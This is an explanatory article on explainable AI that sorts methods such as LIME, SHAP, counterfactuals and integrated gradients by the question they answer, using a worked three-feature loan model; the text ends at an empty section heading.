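# Explainable AI methods classified by the question they answer, and what each can and cannot show

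## What it means to explain a model, with a small loan example

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is research that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. In the 1970s MYCIN, a research program for diagnosing blood infections, could already list the rules behind a diagnosis, because its programmers had written those rules by hand. Most AI systems now learn from data and have no written rules to list. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) traces the field in its current form to 2016, when DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, began funding methods that explain such systems after the fact. The European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation the same year, which gave companies a legal reason to take an interest.

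LIME, SHAP, Grad-CAM and the other methods that came out of this work are all called explanations, but they do not all explain the same thing. Telling them apart requires a few concepts and one model simple enough to calculate in your head.

### Models, scores and decisions

In machine learning, a model is a function that turns an input into an output. It might turn a photograph into the label "cat", or a few facts about a borrower into a number. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, describe how such a function is usually made. Researchers choose a family of candidate functions that have the same structure and differ only in their numerical values (in a neural network, mainly the weights on the connections between its units). They collect training examples that each pair an input with the right answer, such as a past borrower's details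 with a record of whether that borrower repaid. An algorithm then adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the average error on these examples. Finally, the researchers test the resulting function on examples they kept out of training, and if it does well they usually put it to use, though no step in the procedure requires that anyone be able to understand it.

Many models produce a score, which someone then compares with a threshold to make a decision. A lender can change who gets a loan by moving the threshold, without changing the model. A fact about an applicant can also change the score without changing the decision, if the score stays on the same side of the threshold.

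### The loan model

Suppose a lender holds three facts about each applicant, each recorded as 0 or 1: income (1 if high), savings (1 if the applicant has some) and district (which of two parts of town the applicant lives in). The lender has trained a model on past loans, and it has come out as

score = 20 + 40 × income + 20 × savings

The lender approves anyone who scores 60 or more. District is in the lender's data but not in the formula.

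Half the applicants have a high income. Half have savings, independently of income, so each combination of income and savings applies to a quarter of the applicants. Everyone with a high income lives in district 1, and everyone else lives in district 0.

| Income | Savings | District | Share of population | Score | Decision | Applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 25% | 80 | approved | |
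| 1 | 0 | 1 | 25% | 60 | approved | |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 25% | 40 | refused | Ana |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 25% | 20 | refused | Ben |

The mean score is 50. Ana, who has savings but a low income, scores 40. Ben, who has a low income and no savings, scores 20. The lender refuses both.

Savings add 20 points to an applicant's score but never change the decision, which depends only on income. An applicant with a low income scores at most 40, which is too low for approval even with savings, and an applicant with a high income scores 60 without savings, which is enough.

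The lender refuses everyone in district 0 and approves everyone in district 1, although district is not an input to the model. A journalist who had the addresses and decisions but not the formula could reasonably conclude that the model uses addresses.

### Readable and opaque models

The loan model is readable, meaning that its formula serves as the explanation. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) gives a strict test for this. A person should be able to take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation that leads to the output in a reasonable time. Anyone can do that for Ana in a few seconds. Lipton warned against assuming that certain kinds of model are always readable. A formula of the same simple type with a vast number of terms would fail the test, and so would a very deep decision tree. A compact neural network might come closer to passing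 than either.

People often call large neural networks black boxes. Companies do sometimes keep their models secret, but even engineers who can see every weight don't understand them much better. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) argues that a trained network is fully transparent mathematically, but that its mathematical expression generally has no intelligible interpretation in terms of what it models. In a loan formula that adds 40 points for a high income, the number 40 has such an interpretation. A single weight deep inside a large network multiplies the output of one unit on its way to another, and usually has no comparable meaning.

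Stein and Raidl distinguish this opacity of predictions from an opacity of learning, in which even designers with full access to the training process often cannot explain why it went as it did. One of their examples is grokking, where a network suddenly begins to do well on new data long after it has fitted its training data. They trace the difficulty to properties that neural networks share with complex systems in nature, such as sensitivity to starting values. They suggest that some of it may be irreducible, since a learning process without these properties would be a different process. Their argument is cautious and rests on analogy, but it does establish that having access to a process is different from understanding it.

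This is why people want post hoc explanations, which are accounts of a model that a separate method produces after training. Such an account can be useful without showing how the model works internally. Lipton compares this to the way people explain their choices to one another, although nobody can observe how their brains produced them. But a post hoc explanation can also be wrong, just as people can be sincerely mistaken about why they made a choice.

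### An explanation answers a question

Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science to see what people mean by an explanation. He treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question. The finding he emphasizes most is that why-questions are contrastive, meaning that people ask why one thing happened rather than another, often without stating the alternative. Miller calls what happened the fact and the alternative the foil. In one of his examples, someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but a bad one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain that just as well.

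The foil changes the answer for Ana too. If the question is why the lender refused her rather than approved her, the answer is her low income. If it is why she scored 40 when Ben scored 20, the answer is her savings. If it is why she scored 40 when the average applicant scores 50, the answer must include both, because her low income lowers her score and her savings raise it. All three answers are correct, but each would mislead someone who wanted one of the others.

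Miller also reports an argument by the philosopher Peter Lipton (not the author of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*) that contrastive explanations are easier to give. A complete explanation of an event has to list all its causes, but a contrastive one only has to identify what differs between the fact and the foil. An explanation of why Ana outscored Ben can leave out income, since it is the same for both.

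The philosophers Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber, whose objection Miller records, argue that not every why-question has a foil. They hold that people sometimes ask about a plain fact, typically out of curiosity, and that the right answer is then the unbroken chain of causes that led to it. An engineer who wants to know how a network arrives at its outputs may well be asking this kind of question. A refused borrower almost never is, because she has a foil in mind, the different outcome she expected.

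A human listener can often guess the foil from tone and context. An explanation method usually has a comparison built into it, and the user may have a different one in mind. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, argue more broadly that many papers introduce an explanation method without settling which question its output answers. They compare such outputs to ordinary statistics. A mean or a p-value reduces a large dataset to a number, and an explanation does the same to a complicated function. Scientists regularly misread p-values even though the correct reading is known, so they are unlikely to do better with a number that has no agreed reading. Existing methods can be sorted by the question they answer, and seven questions cover many of them.

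A local explanation concerns one input and its output, while a global explanation concerns the model's behaviour over a whole population of inputs. "Ana would have needed 20 more points" is local, and it is false of Ben, who would have needed 40. "Approval depends on income alone" is global. The table here has only four rows, so anyone can check the global statement by reading it. Nobody can do that for a large model with millions of possible inputs, and a local explanation may not hold for the next case.

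### Faithfulness

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately describes what the model does. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either quality without the other. The paper warns of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

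Take the statement that Ana failed because she lives in district 0. It is plausible, and it fits every decision the lender has ever made. It is also unfaithful, because the formula contains no district. Now imagine a different model:

score = 20 + 40 × district + 20 × savings

The second formula gives every person in this population the same score as the original. If the lender used it, the explanation by district would be faithful and the explanation by income would be false. No record of past decisions could show which formula the lender uses. To find out, one would have to see the formula or test a combination that never occurs among real applicants, such as a high income in district 0.

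This is one reason a panel of users cannot certify an explanation by saying that it seems right. Jacovi and Goldberg reject even improved user performance as evidence. They imagine a system that highlights words in a text, supposedly to show what mattered to the model. It highlights random meaningful words when the model is correct and random punctuation when the model is wrong. Users would quickly get better at spotting errors, even though the highlighting would have nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

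Afroogh and colleagues argue that complete faithfulness would defeat the purpose of a post hoc explanation, because if a simpler model matched the original in every respect, the original would not have been a black box. This argument holds for explanations that try to stand in for the whole model, but it is weaker for explanations with a narrower aim. For example, "Approval depends on income alone" leaves out the 20 points for savings but is entirely accurate about the model's decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg also expect any explanation to lose information and to be wrong for some inputs. They conclude that researchers should measure how faithful a method is for a given model, task or region of inputs, instead of asking whether it is faithful or not.

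### Causes in the model and causes in the world

In the test with the unusual applicant, we look for a cause in the model by changing one input and observing the output. A cause is an input or internal part whose change alters the output while everything else stays fixed. Setting Ana's income to 1 raises her score from 40 to 80, which gets her the loan. Setting her savings to 0 lowers her score to 20, but the lender refuses her either way, so her savings are a cause of her score but not of her refusal. Setting her district to 1 changes neither her score nor the lender's decision.

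None of this involves Ana herself. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, make this point by giving each feature two symbols, one for its true value and one for the value entered into the algorithm. The two normally agree, but if a clerk mistypes Ana's income, only the entered value changes, and the model responds just as it would to the same change in her real income. The paper also gives an example with the same structure as income and district, in which two features always agree but the function uses only one. The other is irrelevant to the function, however well it predicts the output. *Counterfactual explainability and analysis of variance* (2024) gives a more everyday example, in which a television presenter reads out a weather model's forecast, so the two forecasts are always identical even though only the model can forecast the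 weather.

A cause in the world is a factor that, when changed, alters the real circumstances that the inputs record. Credit scoring shows how much this can differ from a cause in the model. Lipton notes that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, counts a borrower's debt ratio among its inputs, and that borrowers can improve the ratio by asking for higher credit limits while spending as before. This raises their score without changing their ability to repay a debt.

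The loan formula also doesn't show why district and income coincide. District 0 may have few well-paid jobs, so that living there keeps incomes down, or rents in district 1 may keep out anyone with a low income. These explanations would call for different policies, but the formula and every score in the table would be the same under both.

A model can even depend on an input that has no statistical relation to the outcome. Afroogh and colleagues describe a loan model in which age does not predict default but distorts other facts that do, so the model uses age to subtract the distortion. A method that reports age as important describes this model correctly, but a reader would be wrong to conclude that age affects default.

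Researchers often take this step. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 181 business research papers that had used LIME or SHAP and found that about 42.5% of them treated explanations of a model as evidence about the data behind it. The study then tested the step on simulated data with known relationships. The explanations often looked reasonable on average but varied widely, and some were far off even when the model predicted well. High accuracy was therefore necessary but not sufficient for an explanation to match the data. Among the properties of the data, correlation between features contributed most to the errors, and income and district are the extreme case of such correlation.

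The step is sometimes legitimate. *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (2024) sets out conditions under which the effect of changing an input in the model matches a causal effect in the world, and warns of the risk when relevant variables are unobserved. Someone has to argue from knowledge of the subject that those conditions hold, because the model cannot show that they do. Wang and colleagues would use explanations to form hypotheses about the world and other methods to test them.

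## Seven questions asked of a model, and the classifications built on them

### Sorting by technique

Surveys usually sort explanation methods by how they work. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, sets out the common distinctions. An explanation may be built in, as in a readable model, or post hoc. Post hoc methods may be local or global, and they may be model-specific (working on only one kind of model) or model-agnostic (working on any).

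These labels help to settle whether someone can use a method. An auditor who can send applications to a lender's model but cannot see inside it needs a model-agnostic method. But suppose Ana asks for an explanation that is local, model-agnostic and post hoc. LIME, SHAP, counterfactual explanations and anchors all fit that description, although Ana might find one of their outputs useful and the others useless. LIME fits a simple linear model to the original model's behaviour near one input, and SHAP divides the credit for a score among the features. Both would give Ana a number for each of her features. A counterfactual explanation would show her that the lender would have approved an application identical to hers except for a high income. An anchor is a rule that guarantees the same result for every input it covers, and hers would be "applicants with a low income are refused".

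The labels also separate methods that serve similar purposes. Grad-CAM uses a neural network's internal values to show which regions of an image mattered, so it is model-specific. Occlusion covers parts of the image and measures how the output changes, so it works on any model. Someone who wants to know which parts of an X-ray influenced a model's output could use either.

Readable models are hard to place for a different reason. Liao and Varshney (2022), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, point out that a shallow decision tree can serve several purposes. One can display the whole tree to show the model's general logic, highlight the path that one applicant took, or follow another path to see what would have happened otherwise. Calling the tree's explanation "built in" doesn't specify which of these a person wants. Methods that combine techniques are also hard to place. Zhong notes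 that a method that uses attributions to guide a search for counterfactuals can carry several valid labels.

Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) make a more general complaint in *Questioning the AI*. (This is Sarah Miller; a different Miller wrote *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*.) They list four dimensions that surveys commonly use, and only one, the scope of the explanation, corresponds to something a user might want to know. The other three matter mainly to data scientists: the complexity of the model, the kinds of model a method works on, and the stage of development at which someone applies it.

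### The question bank

Their alternative is a question bank, a list of typical questions that people ask about AI systems. They worked out which questions each kind of explanation from existing algorithms could answer, and took part of the list from earlier research on software that adapts to its user's situation. They then discussed the list in interviews with 20 designers and user-experience specialists at IBM and added the new questions that came up.

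Liao and Varshney describe the result as more than 50 questions in nine categories. Three categories concern a model's performance, its training data and the scope of its output. The other six concern how it gets from an input to an output, and for the loan model each has a short answer:

- *How* does the model work in general? It starts at 20 and adds 40 points for a high income and 20 for savings.
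- *Why* did Ana get this result? Her savings added 20 points and her income added none, which left her at 40.
- *Why not* a different result? Her income is low, and nobody with a low income can reach 60.
- *How to be that*: what change would have produced the other result? A high income.
- *How to still be this*: what could change without altering the result? Her savings, since the lender would have refused her without them too.
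- *What if* one input were different? Without savings, she would have scored 20.

Liao and Varshney put LIME, SHAP and anchors under *why*, and counterfactual explanations under both *why not* and *how to be that*. They admit that the difference between those two can be subtle. Someone surprised by a refusal may ask *why not*, while someone who wants to overturn it asks *how to be that* and needs to know about small or achievable changes. They also put anchors under *how to still be this*, because a rule that guarantees a result also shows what can vary without affecting it.

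Partial dependence plots, which show how a model's average output changes with one feature, appear under both *how* and *what if*. They fit *what if* rather loosely. In the loan model, the plot for income would rise from 30 to 70 because it averages over people with and without savings, but Ana's own score would rise from 40 to 80. An individual conditional expectation plot, which Liao and Varshney also list, would answer her *what if* question by showing the same curve for her application alone.

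The evidence behind the question bank is useful but narrow. All the interviewees worked for one company, and all but two were based in the United States. They were designers, who reported users' questions secondhand. The initial list of questions was based on what algorithms could already do, so it may have steered the interviews towards questions that already had answers. Liao and colleagues did not claim that the list was complete.

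Even so, the bank includes many questions that researchers had neglected. For *Explaining the Road Not Taken*, Shen and Huang (2021) collected 218 papers on explaining language-processing systems, published between 2015 and 2020. They classified each by the form of its explanations and matched the forms to 43 questions from the bank. About 44% of the work used feature attribution, typically by highlighting parts of the input text. Sixteen of the questions were about outcomes that the system had not produced, such as why it predicted one thing instead of another, but only three papers focused on counterfactual explanations. Ten questions, mostly about a system's limits and possible uses, matched none of the forms well. The form of an explanation is only a rough guide to the question it answers, and the count covers one field up to 2020, but it still shows that researchers in that field had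 put much more effort into explaining why a system produced an outcome than why it didn't produce a different one.

### Sorting by who asks and for what purpose

In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, Zednik (2019) begins with the people around a model, and his main example is also a system that scores loan applicants. He adapts a scheme that the neuroscientist David Marr devised for studying vision into four questions: *what* the system does (which output it gives for which input), *why* it does that (which regularity in its surroundings its behaviour follows), *how* it gets from input to output, step by step, and *where* those steps take place (in which physical components).

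A bank teller who enters the data mostly needs to know *what*. The employee who makes the final decision, the regulator and the applicant need to know *why*. *How* and *where* matter mainly to the engineers who repair or improve the system, though an applicant may care *where* if the bank processes her data in another country.

Zednik's *why* differs from the *why* in the question bank. An answer to the bank's question about Ana mentions only her application and the model. An answer to Zednik's would have to connect the model to the world, for example by saying that low income counts against her because past borrowers with low incomes repaid less often. That explanation might be false even if the formula is exactly as the lender describes it.

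He thinks a heat map, which highlights the parts of an image that contributed most to an output, can answer this kind of *why* when the highlighted pixels together look like something a person recognizes. His example is an old and probably apocryphal story about a network that seemed to distinguish friendly tanks from enemy tanks. The photographs of friendly tanks were all taken on a sunny day and those of enemy tanks on a cloudy one, and the network had learned to tell sunny from cloudy. A heat map would probably have highlighted clouds, which would have shown what the network used, but somebody would still have had to look through the photographs to discover that clouds and enemy tanks went together.

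For *how* questions, Zednik turns to methods that examine a model's internal parts. He describes an experiment on a network that generates pictures of churches and their surroundings. Researchers found the units associated with trees and, by switching them off, could control whether trees appeared without spoiling the pictures.

Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, sorts explanations by what a person could change with their help. Different explanations identify different places to intervene. There are four types:

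- A diagnostic explanation identifies what in the input or the model led to a particular output. Yao puts LIME, heat maps and Shapley values (the idea from game theory behind SHAP) here.
- An expectation explanation describes regularities in the model's behaviour, so that people know what to expect from it. Readable models make this easier.
- An explication makes an output understandable to a particular person, which is partly a matter of good interface design.
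- A role explanation justifies using the model for a given job at all, and may refer to regulations or to the people who review its decisions.

In Ana's case, a diagnostic explanation would trace the refusal to her income. A role explanation would have to justify letting a formula with two inputs decide who gets a loan. Neither can replace the other. Yao compares current methods to a flight recorder. A crash investigation starts with the recorder's data, but the causes often lie partly with the crew, the maintenance or the industry's rules. Yao would therefore rather call such methods "AI Model Diagnostics", so that people don't give them undue authority.

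The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have also organized the subject by purpose. Their technical specification TS 6254, *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), covers the objectives of ten kinds of stakeholder, including developers, users, auditors, public authorities and "AI subjects", the people in Ana's position. It then lists properties on which explanations differ, such as the expertise of the audience and whether the output is numeric, visual or textual. A later part groups the methods by technique and divides post hoc methods into local and global.

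A draft that ISO/IEC circulated in March 2025 gives two sample objectives: finding the causes of an incorrect decision and making sure that a system decided for the right reasons. Its definition of an explanation covers both a rationale, which identifies what affected the decision, and a justification, which only has to be sufficient for choosing that decision. If the lender had used the formula with district in place of income, Ana's low income would arguably count as a justification for refusing her, but not as the rationale. Someone checking whether the lender refused her for the right reasons needs the rationale.

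### Where the classifications disagree

Karimi (2026), in *Position*, divides methods into three groups as part of an argument that explanation requires a causal model. Methods that explain the data answer *what*, those that explain the model answer *how*, and those that explain a decision answer *why* or *why not*. The first group includes clustering, which could find groups among the lender's applicants without using the loan model. Karimi puts LIME and SHAP under *how*, although the question bank puts them under *why*. The table shows where each scheme places some common methods. A dash means that the scheme does not place that method.

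| Method | Question bank | Zednik | Yao | Karimi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | why | what, why | diagnostic | how |
| SHAP | why | – | diagnostic | how |
| Heat maps | why | what, why | diagnostic | how |
| Partial dependence plots | how, what if | – | – | how |
| Counterfactual explanations | why not, how to be that | – | – | why (not) |

A list of numbers for Ana's features looks like an answer to one of Karimi's sample questions about decisions, "Why does the model make a specific decision for a given input?", but his strict reading of *why* gives him a reason to put attributions elsewhere. He holds that answering a *why* question involves finding the smallest changes to the input that would alter the output, and an attribution does not identify such a change. Ana could learn that her income lowered her score and her savings raised it, and still not know what would have brought her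 to 60. Karimi's reading is close to Miller's contrastive one, while the question bank uses a looser *why* and keeps the contrast for *why not*.

The division into local and global also gives unclear results. Concept methods describe a model in terms that people have defined, such as "striped", instead of in terms of pixels. TCAV, a well-known concept method, has a local stage and a global one. With pictures of zebras, for example, it first measures for each picture whether the zebra score would rise if the network's internal activity moved slightly in the direction associated with stripes. This stage is local because each measurement concerns one picture. TCAV then reports the percentage of zebra pictures for which the score would rise, which is global because it concerns the whole class. Karimi puts TCAV among the methods that explain specific decisions, which would make it local. Writers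 also classify counterfactual explanations differently. Liao and Varshney follow a scheme that gives these explanations their own category, and note that other writers count them as local.

### Explanations as statistics of a function

It is easier to compare methods by what they take in and what they return. Bordt and colleagues do this by giving their analogy with statistics a mathematical form. They define a statistic of a function as a rule

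F(f, D, x) = a short list of numbers

where f is the model, D is a distribution over inputs (in effect, a population) and x is one particular input. A statistic does not have to use all three. The mean score of 50 uses the loan model and the population of applicants, but no particular applicant. A search for the closest application that the lender would have approved uses the model and Ana's application, but no population. SHAP uses all three, so it depends on the model, on one decision and on a population at once. A classifier who has to choose a single heading for it can reasonably choose more than one.

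Explanations of neural networks often need more than the function f. Two networks may give the same output for every image but compute it differently, and a method like Grad-CAM depends on that internal computation. For such methods, Bordt and colleagues would replace f with the network's full set of parameters.

Their definition is deliberately broad. A model's error rate and measures of its fairness are both statistics of a function. A statistic need not be faithful or useful, or even answer a question. To answer one, it must have what Bordt and colleagues call an interpretation, which means that it formalizes an idea people already have and that the connection between the formula and the idea is clear.

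Nobody can strictly prove such a connection, because the original idea is informal. But Bordt and colleagues describe two kinds of argument that come close to a proof. One is convergence, where people formalize an idea in different ways and the results are equivalent, as happened in the 1930s with the idea of a computable function. The other is derivation, where one lists the properties that any formalization should have and proves that only one candidate has them all.

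Counterfactual explanations meet this standard because they formalize the question "What would need to change to get a different prediction?", and the answer for one person clearly need not hold for another. Anchors also meet it, but according to Bordt and colleagues, feature attributions do not. Feature attribution methods are all meant to show which features are important, yet they often give very different results for the same prediction, so they cannot all be formalizing the same idea.

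This is a good argument against treating "importance" as a single quantity, but a weaker one against individual methods. If researchers state an attribution's baseline and what it changes, the attribution may answer a narrower question than "which features are important?", and others can check the answer.

### The seven questions

Classifying methods by question therefore works better when the questions are specific. The seven below start with a question about a single score and end with one about the world outside the model.

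| Question | Kind of output | Example method |
|---|---|---|
| Which inputs moved this score? | A positive or negative number for each feature | SHAP |
| Which part of the image counted? | A heat map over the image | Grad-CAM |
| What different input would have changed the decision? | A changed input that gets a different decision | Counterfactual explanation |
| How does the model behave overall? | A curve, a ranking of features or a simpler model | Partial dependence plot |
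| What does the model compute inside? | Internal parts and their effects on the output | Switching off internal units |
| Which training data produced the output? | Training examples with their estimated influence | Influence functions |
| What would happen in the world if someone acted? | The predicted result of an action | Structural causal model |

Images have a separate question because a pixel has no fixed meaning. The top left pixel may show sky in one photograph and a wall in the next, whereas the savings field means the same thing in every loan application. The useful answer is therefore a region of the image that a person can look at.

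*What if* questions are counterfactual questions in reverse, so they do not need a separate row. Someone who asks what Ana would have scored without savings has already chosen the change and can run the model again to get the result, whereas someone who asks what would have got her the loan starts with the result and may need to search for the change.

The table leaves out some reasonable questions: whether the model predicts well, whether Ana understands what the lender tells her, and whether a lender should use such a model at all. These belong with the question bank's performance category and with Yao's explications and role explanations.

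The seven questions also differ in how much information an answer requires. Finding which inputs moved a score, what would have changed a decision, or how the model behaves overall requires at most the model as a function, a population and an input. Finding what the model computes internally also requires its parameters. Tracing an output to training data requires the data and some knowledge of the training procedure. For example, one can read from the loan formula that a high income earns 40 points, but only the records of past loans could show which borrowers' data led to 40 points instead of 30.

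Even complete access to the model and its training is not enough to answer the question about the world. Suppose Ana is considering a move to district 1. Changing the district on her application would not change her score, but moving might change her other entries. Her score would rise to 80 if the move helped her get a well-paid job, or fall to 20 if higher rent used up her savings. Which would happen depends on the town and its economy.

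## LIME and SHAP giving different reasons for one score

People who want to know which inputs moved a score usually use feature attribution, which gives each feature a number. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used LIME, SHAP or related methods in their daily work at three American companies in technology and financial services. Of these, 22 said they almost always applied more than one method to a prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

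The differing numbers did not bother the interviewees, since all but one thought that values from different methods cannot be compared directly. They said two methods disagreed when the methods picked different top features, ranked them in a different order or gave a feature opposite signs. One interviewee had seen one explanation in which a bankruptcy counted towards refusing a loan and another in which it counted towards granting it, and would have trusted the prediction only with the first explanation.

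When LIME and SHAP give different reasons for one score, one of them may be wrong, or both may be right about different things. Ana's score of 40 is a simple example of how both can be right.

### LIME step by step

Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) in 2016. It imitates the model near one input with a simple surrogate, in three steps:

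1. Make many altered copies of the input and run the model on each.
2. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
3. Find the linear formula that best matches the model's outputs on the copies, counting errors on heavily weighted copies for more. The slopes of this formula are the explanation.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, write the third step as a search for the surrogate that minimizes

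sum over copies of weight × (model's output − surrogate's output)² + penalty

The penalty grows with the complexity of the surrogate, and usually keeps the explanation short by leaving some features out.

Each of Ana's three entries is 0 or 1, so only eight versions of her application are possible. Without a penalty, one surrogate matches all eight scores exactly: 20 + 40 × income + 20 × savings + 0 × district. LIME therefore returns slopes of 40, 20 and 0. The weights make no difference here because this surrogate has no errors to weight.

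LIME gets the district right only because some copies are impossible applications, such as one with a high income in district 0. If all the copies resembled real applications, income and district would always match, and any two slopes that add up to 40 would fit equally well.

A penalty can change the explanation. If it allowed only one feature and all eight copies had the same weight, the best surrogate would be 30 + 40 × income. The explanation would omit savings, although they are worth 20 points to Ana.

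The slope of 40 for income means that the score rises with income, not that Ana's own income raised her score. One can also fit the surrogate to a record of which of Ana's entries each copy keeps, which is how Sarpong and Commey define LIME. Keeping her low income lowers her score by 40 points compared with switching it, and keeping her savings raises it by 20, so the same procedure then returns −40, +20 and 0. A user who does not know which version produced the numbers could easily misread the sign.

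### SHAP step by step

Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) in 2017. It uses a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. SHAP treats the features as the players and divides among them the difference between one person's score and the average score. Ana scored 40 and the average is 50, so SHAP divides −10 points among her features.

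The method starts with none of Ana's entries and adds them one at a time, measuring how much the expected score changes with each. This requires a value function, v(S), which gives the expected score when only the entries in the set S are present. The loan formula cannot run on an incomplete application, so someone has to decide how to fill in the missing entries, and there are two common ways to do this.

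The independent version fills them in from randomly chosen applicants, whatever Ana's other entries are. The conditional version fills them in only from applicants who match Ana on the entries already present. (Researchers often call the independent version "interventional" or "marginal".)

| Ana's entries present | Expected score, independent | Expected score, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| none | 50 | 50 |
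| income | 30 | 30 |
| savings | 60 | 60 |
| district | 50 | 30 |
| income, savings | 40 | 40 |
| income, district | 30 | 30 |
| savings, district | 60 | 40 |
| all three | 40 | 40 |

The two versions differ in two rows. If only Ana's district is present, the independent version still draws her income from the whole population, so the expected score stays at 50. The conditional version draws it from people in district 0, who all have low incomes, so the expected score falls to 30.

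The change an entry makes can depend on which entries are already there, so SHAP averages the change over every possible order, and three features have six. In the independent version, the order doesn't matter. Adding income always lowers the expected score by 20, adding savings always raises it by 10, and adding district never changes it, so Ana's attributions are −20, +10 and 0.

In the conditional version, savings again add 10 in every order. Whichever of income and district comes before the other lowers the expected score by 20, and the other then changes nothing because it adds no information. Each precedes the other in three of the six orders, so each gets an average of −10. Ana's attributions are now −10 for income, +10 for savings and −10 for district, even though the formula does not contain district.

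Shapley's formula gives the same averages without listing the orders. For d features, the share of feature i is

φᵢ = sum over all sets S without i of [|S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is the change that feature i makes when it joins the set S. The first is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. With three features, it is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 when S has one member and 1/3 when S has two. In the conditional version, Ana's income changes the expected score by −20 if it joins the empty set or savings alone, and by 0 if district is already present. Its share is therefore (1/3 + 1/6) × (−20) = −10.

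SHAP values must also add up to the difference between the person's score and the average. Both versions do, since −20 + 10 + 0 and −10 + 10 − 10 both equal −10. The sum is a useful check on the arithmetic, but it can't be used to choose between the versions.

SHAP values also don't measure what would happen if an entry changed. Removing Ana's savings would lower her score by 20 points, but their SHAP value is only 10 because SHAP compares her with a population in which half the people have savings.

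The number of sets doubles with each feature, from eight for three features to more than a million for 20, so most software works with a sample. KernelSHAP, a common version, fits a linear surrogate to partly filled-in inputs, much as LIME does, but uses weights that make the slopes equal the Shapley values when the fit includes every set. LIME would also return −20, +10 and 0 for Ana if it used the same partly filled-in applications and no penalty, because her score is a plain sum. If the features interacted in the formula, the different weights could lead to different answers.

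### Whether an unused feature should get a share

Shapley proved that only one way of dividing a game's winnings among its players meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable players get equal shares, a player who never changes the result gets nothing, and a player's share in two combined games is the sum of their shares in each. The proof assumes that someone has already chosen the value function, so it does not establish that SHAP values are the correct attribution, though people sometimes take it that way.

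In the loan model, Shapley's conditions give different attributions depending on the value function. In the independent version, district never changes the expected score, so it must get nothing. In the conditional version, district does change the expected score and is interchangeable with income, so the two must get equal shares. Each result is the only one that meets the conditions, given its value function. Sarpong and Commey cite work showing that people have used the name "Shapley values" for at least four different quantities when explaining models, and that these quantities differ even on simple examples.

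Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the independent version for almost all uses. They distinguish a feature's true value from the value entered into the algorithm. The model's output depends only on the entered values, so a feature the model does not use should get zero attribution. If the lender replaced income in its formula with district, the independent version would change to −20 for district and 0 for income. The conditional version would give −10, +10 and −10 for both formulas, because they produce the same score for every real applicant.

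The argument against the independent version is that it runs the model on people who do not exist. This is harmless with the loan formula, which treats a high income in district 0 like any other. But a neural network trained on this population would have had no such person in its training data, so its training would not have determined what score to give one. Kjersti Aas, Martin Jullum and Anders Løland, whose work on risk management Sarpong and Commey describe, prefer the conditional version for this reason. They argue that scores for impossible inputs can lead to implausibly large attributions when features are strongly correlated.

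The conditional version is also useful. A journalist who learns only that Ana lives in district 0 should lower their estimate of her score from 50 to 30, and the conditional version reflects that change. It can show that people in some districts tend to get low scores, whatever the reason. But it requires estimating how each feature depends on the others, which is hard when there are many features.

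The independent version is better for finding out what the lender's model did with Ana's application, as long as the model behaves sensibly on unusual inputs. The conditional version shows what her details reveal. Someone who read its −10 for district as a cause in the model would accuse the lender of using addresses, which the formula doesn't include.

The name SHAP can refer to either the independent version or the one based on conditional averages. KernelSHAP uses the independent version by default, while TreeSHAP, an exact method for models built from decision trees, can compute either. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, define SHAP using only conditional averages. For data in tables, Sarpong and Commey suggest reporting the independent version by default and discussing the conditional one where features are meaningfully related.

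### Integrated gradients and the choice of baseline

Integrated gradients is an attribution method for models whose output changes smoothly with the input, as in most neural networks. It starts from a baseline input, moves in a straight line to the real one and tracks the gradient, which is the slope of the output with respect to each feature. A feature's share is

(its value − its baseline value) × (its average slope along the line)

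Averaging the slope along the line accounts for changes in the output that the slope at the end may not reflect. Sarpong and Commey give the example of f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), which rises steeply from 0 and then flattens. Between x = 0 and x = 1 it rises by 0.993, but its slope at x = 1 is only 0.034. Judged by the final slope alone, the input would seem hardly to matter, while integrated gradients attributes the full 0.993 to it.

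If we let the entries in the loan formula take values between 0 and 1, the slopes are 40, 20 and 0 everywhere, so Ana's attributions depend only on the choice of baseline. Against an average applicant with 0.5 in every field, they are −20, +10 and 0, the same as in the independent version of SHAP. Against Ben, they are 0, +20 and 0. Against an approved applicant with savings, they are −40, 0 and 0. Each set adds up to the difference between Ana's score and the baseline's score. The baseline corresponds to the foil in Miller's account of why-questions, and choosing a different one changes the question.

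### How far the methods disagreed

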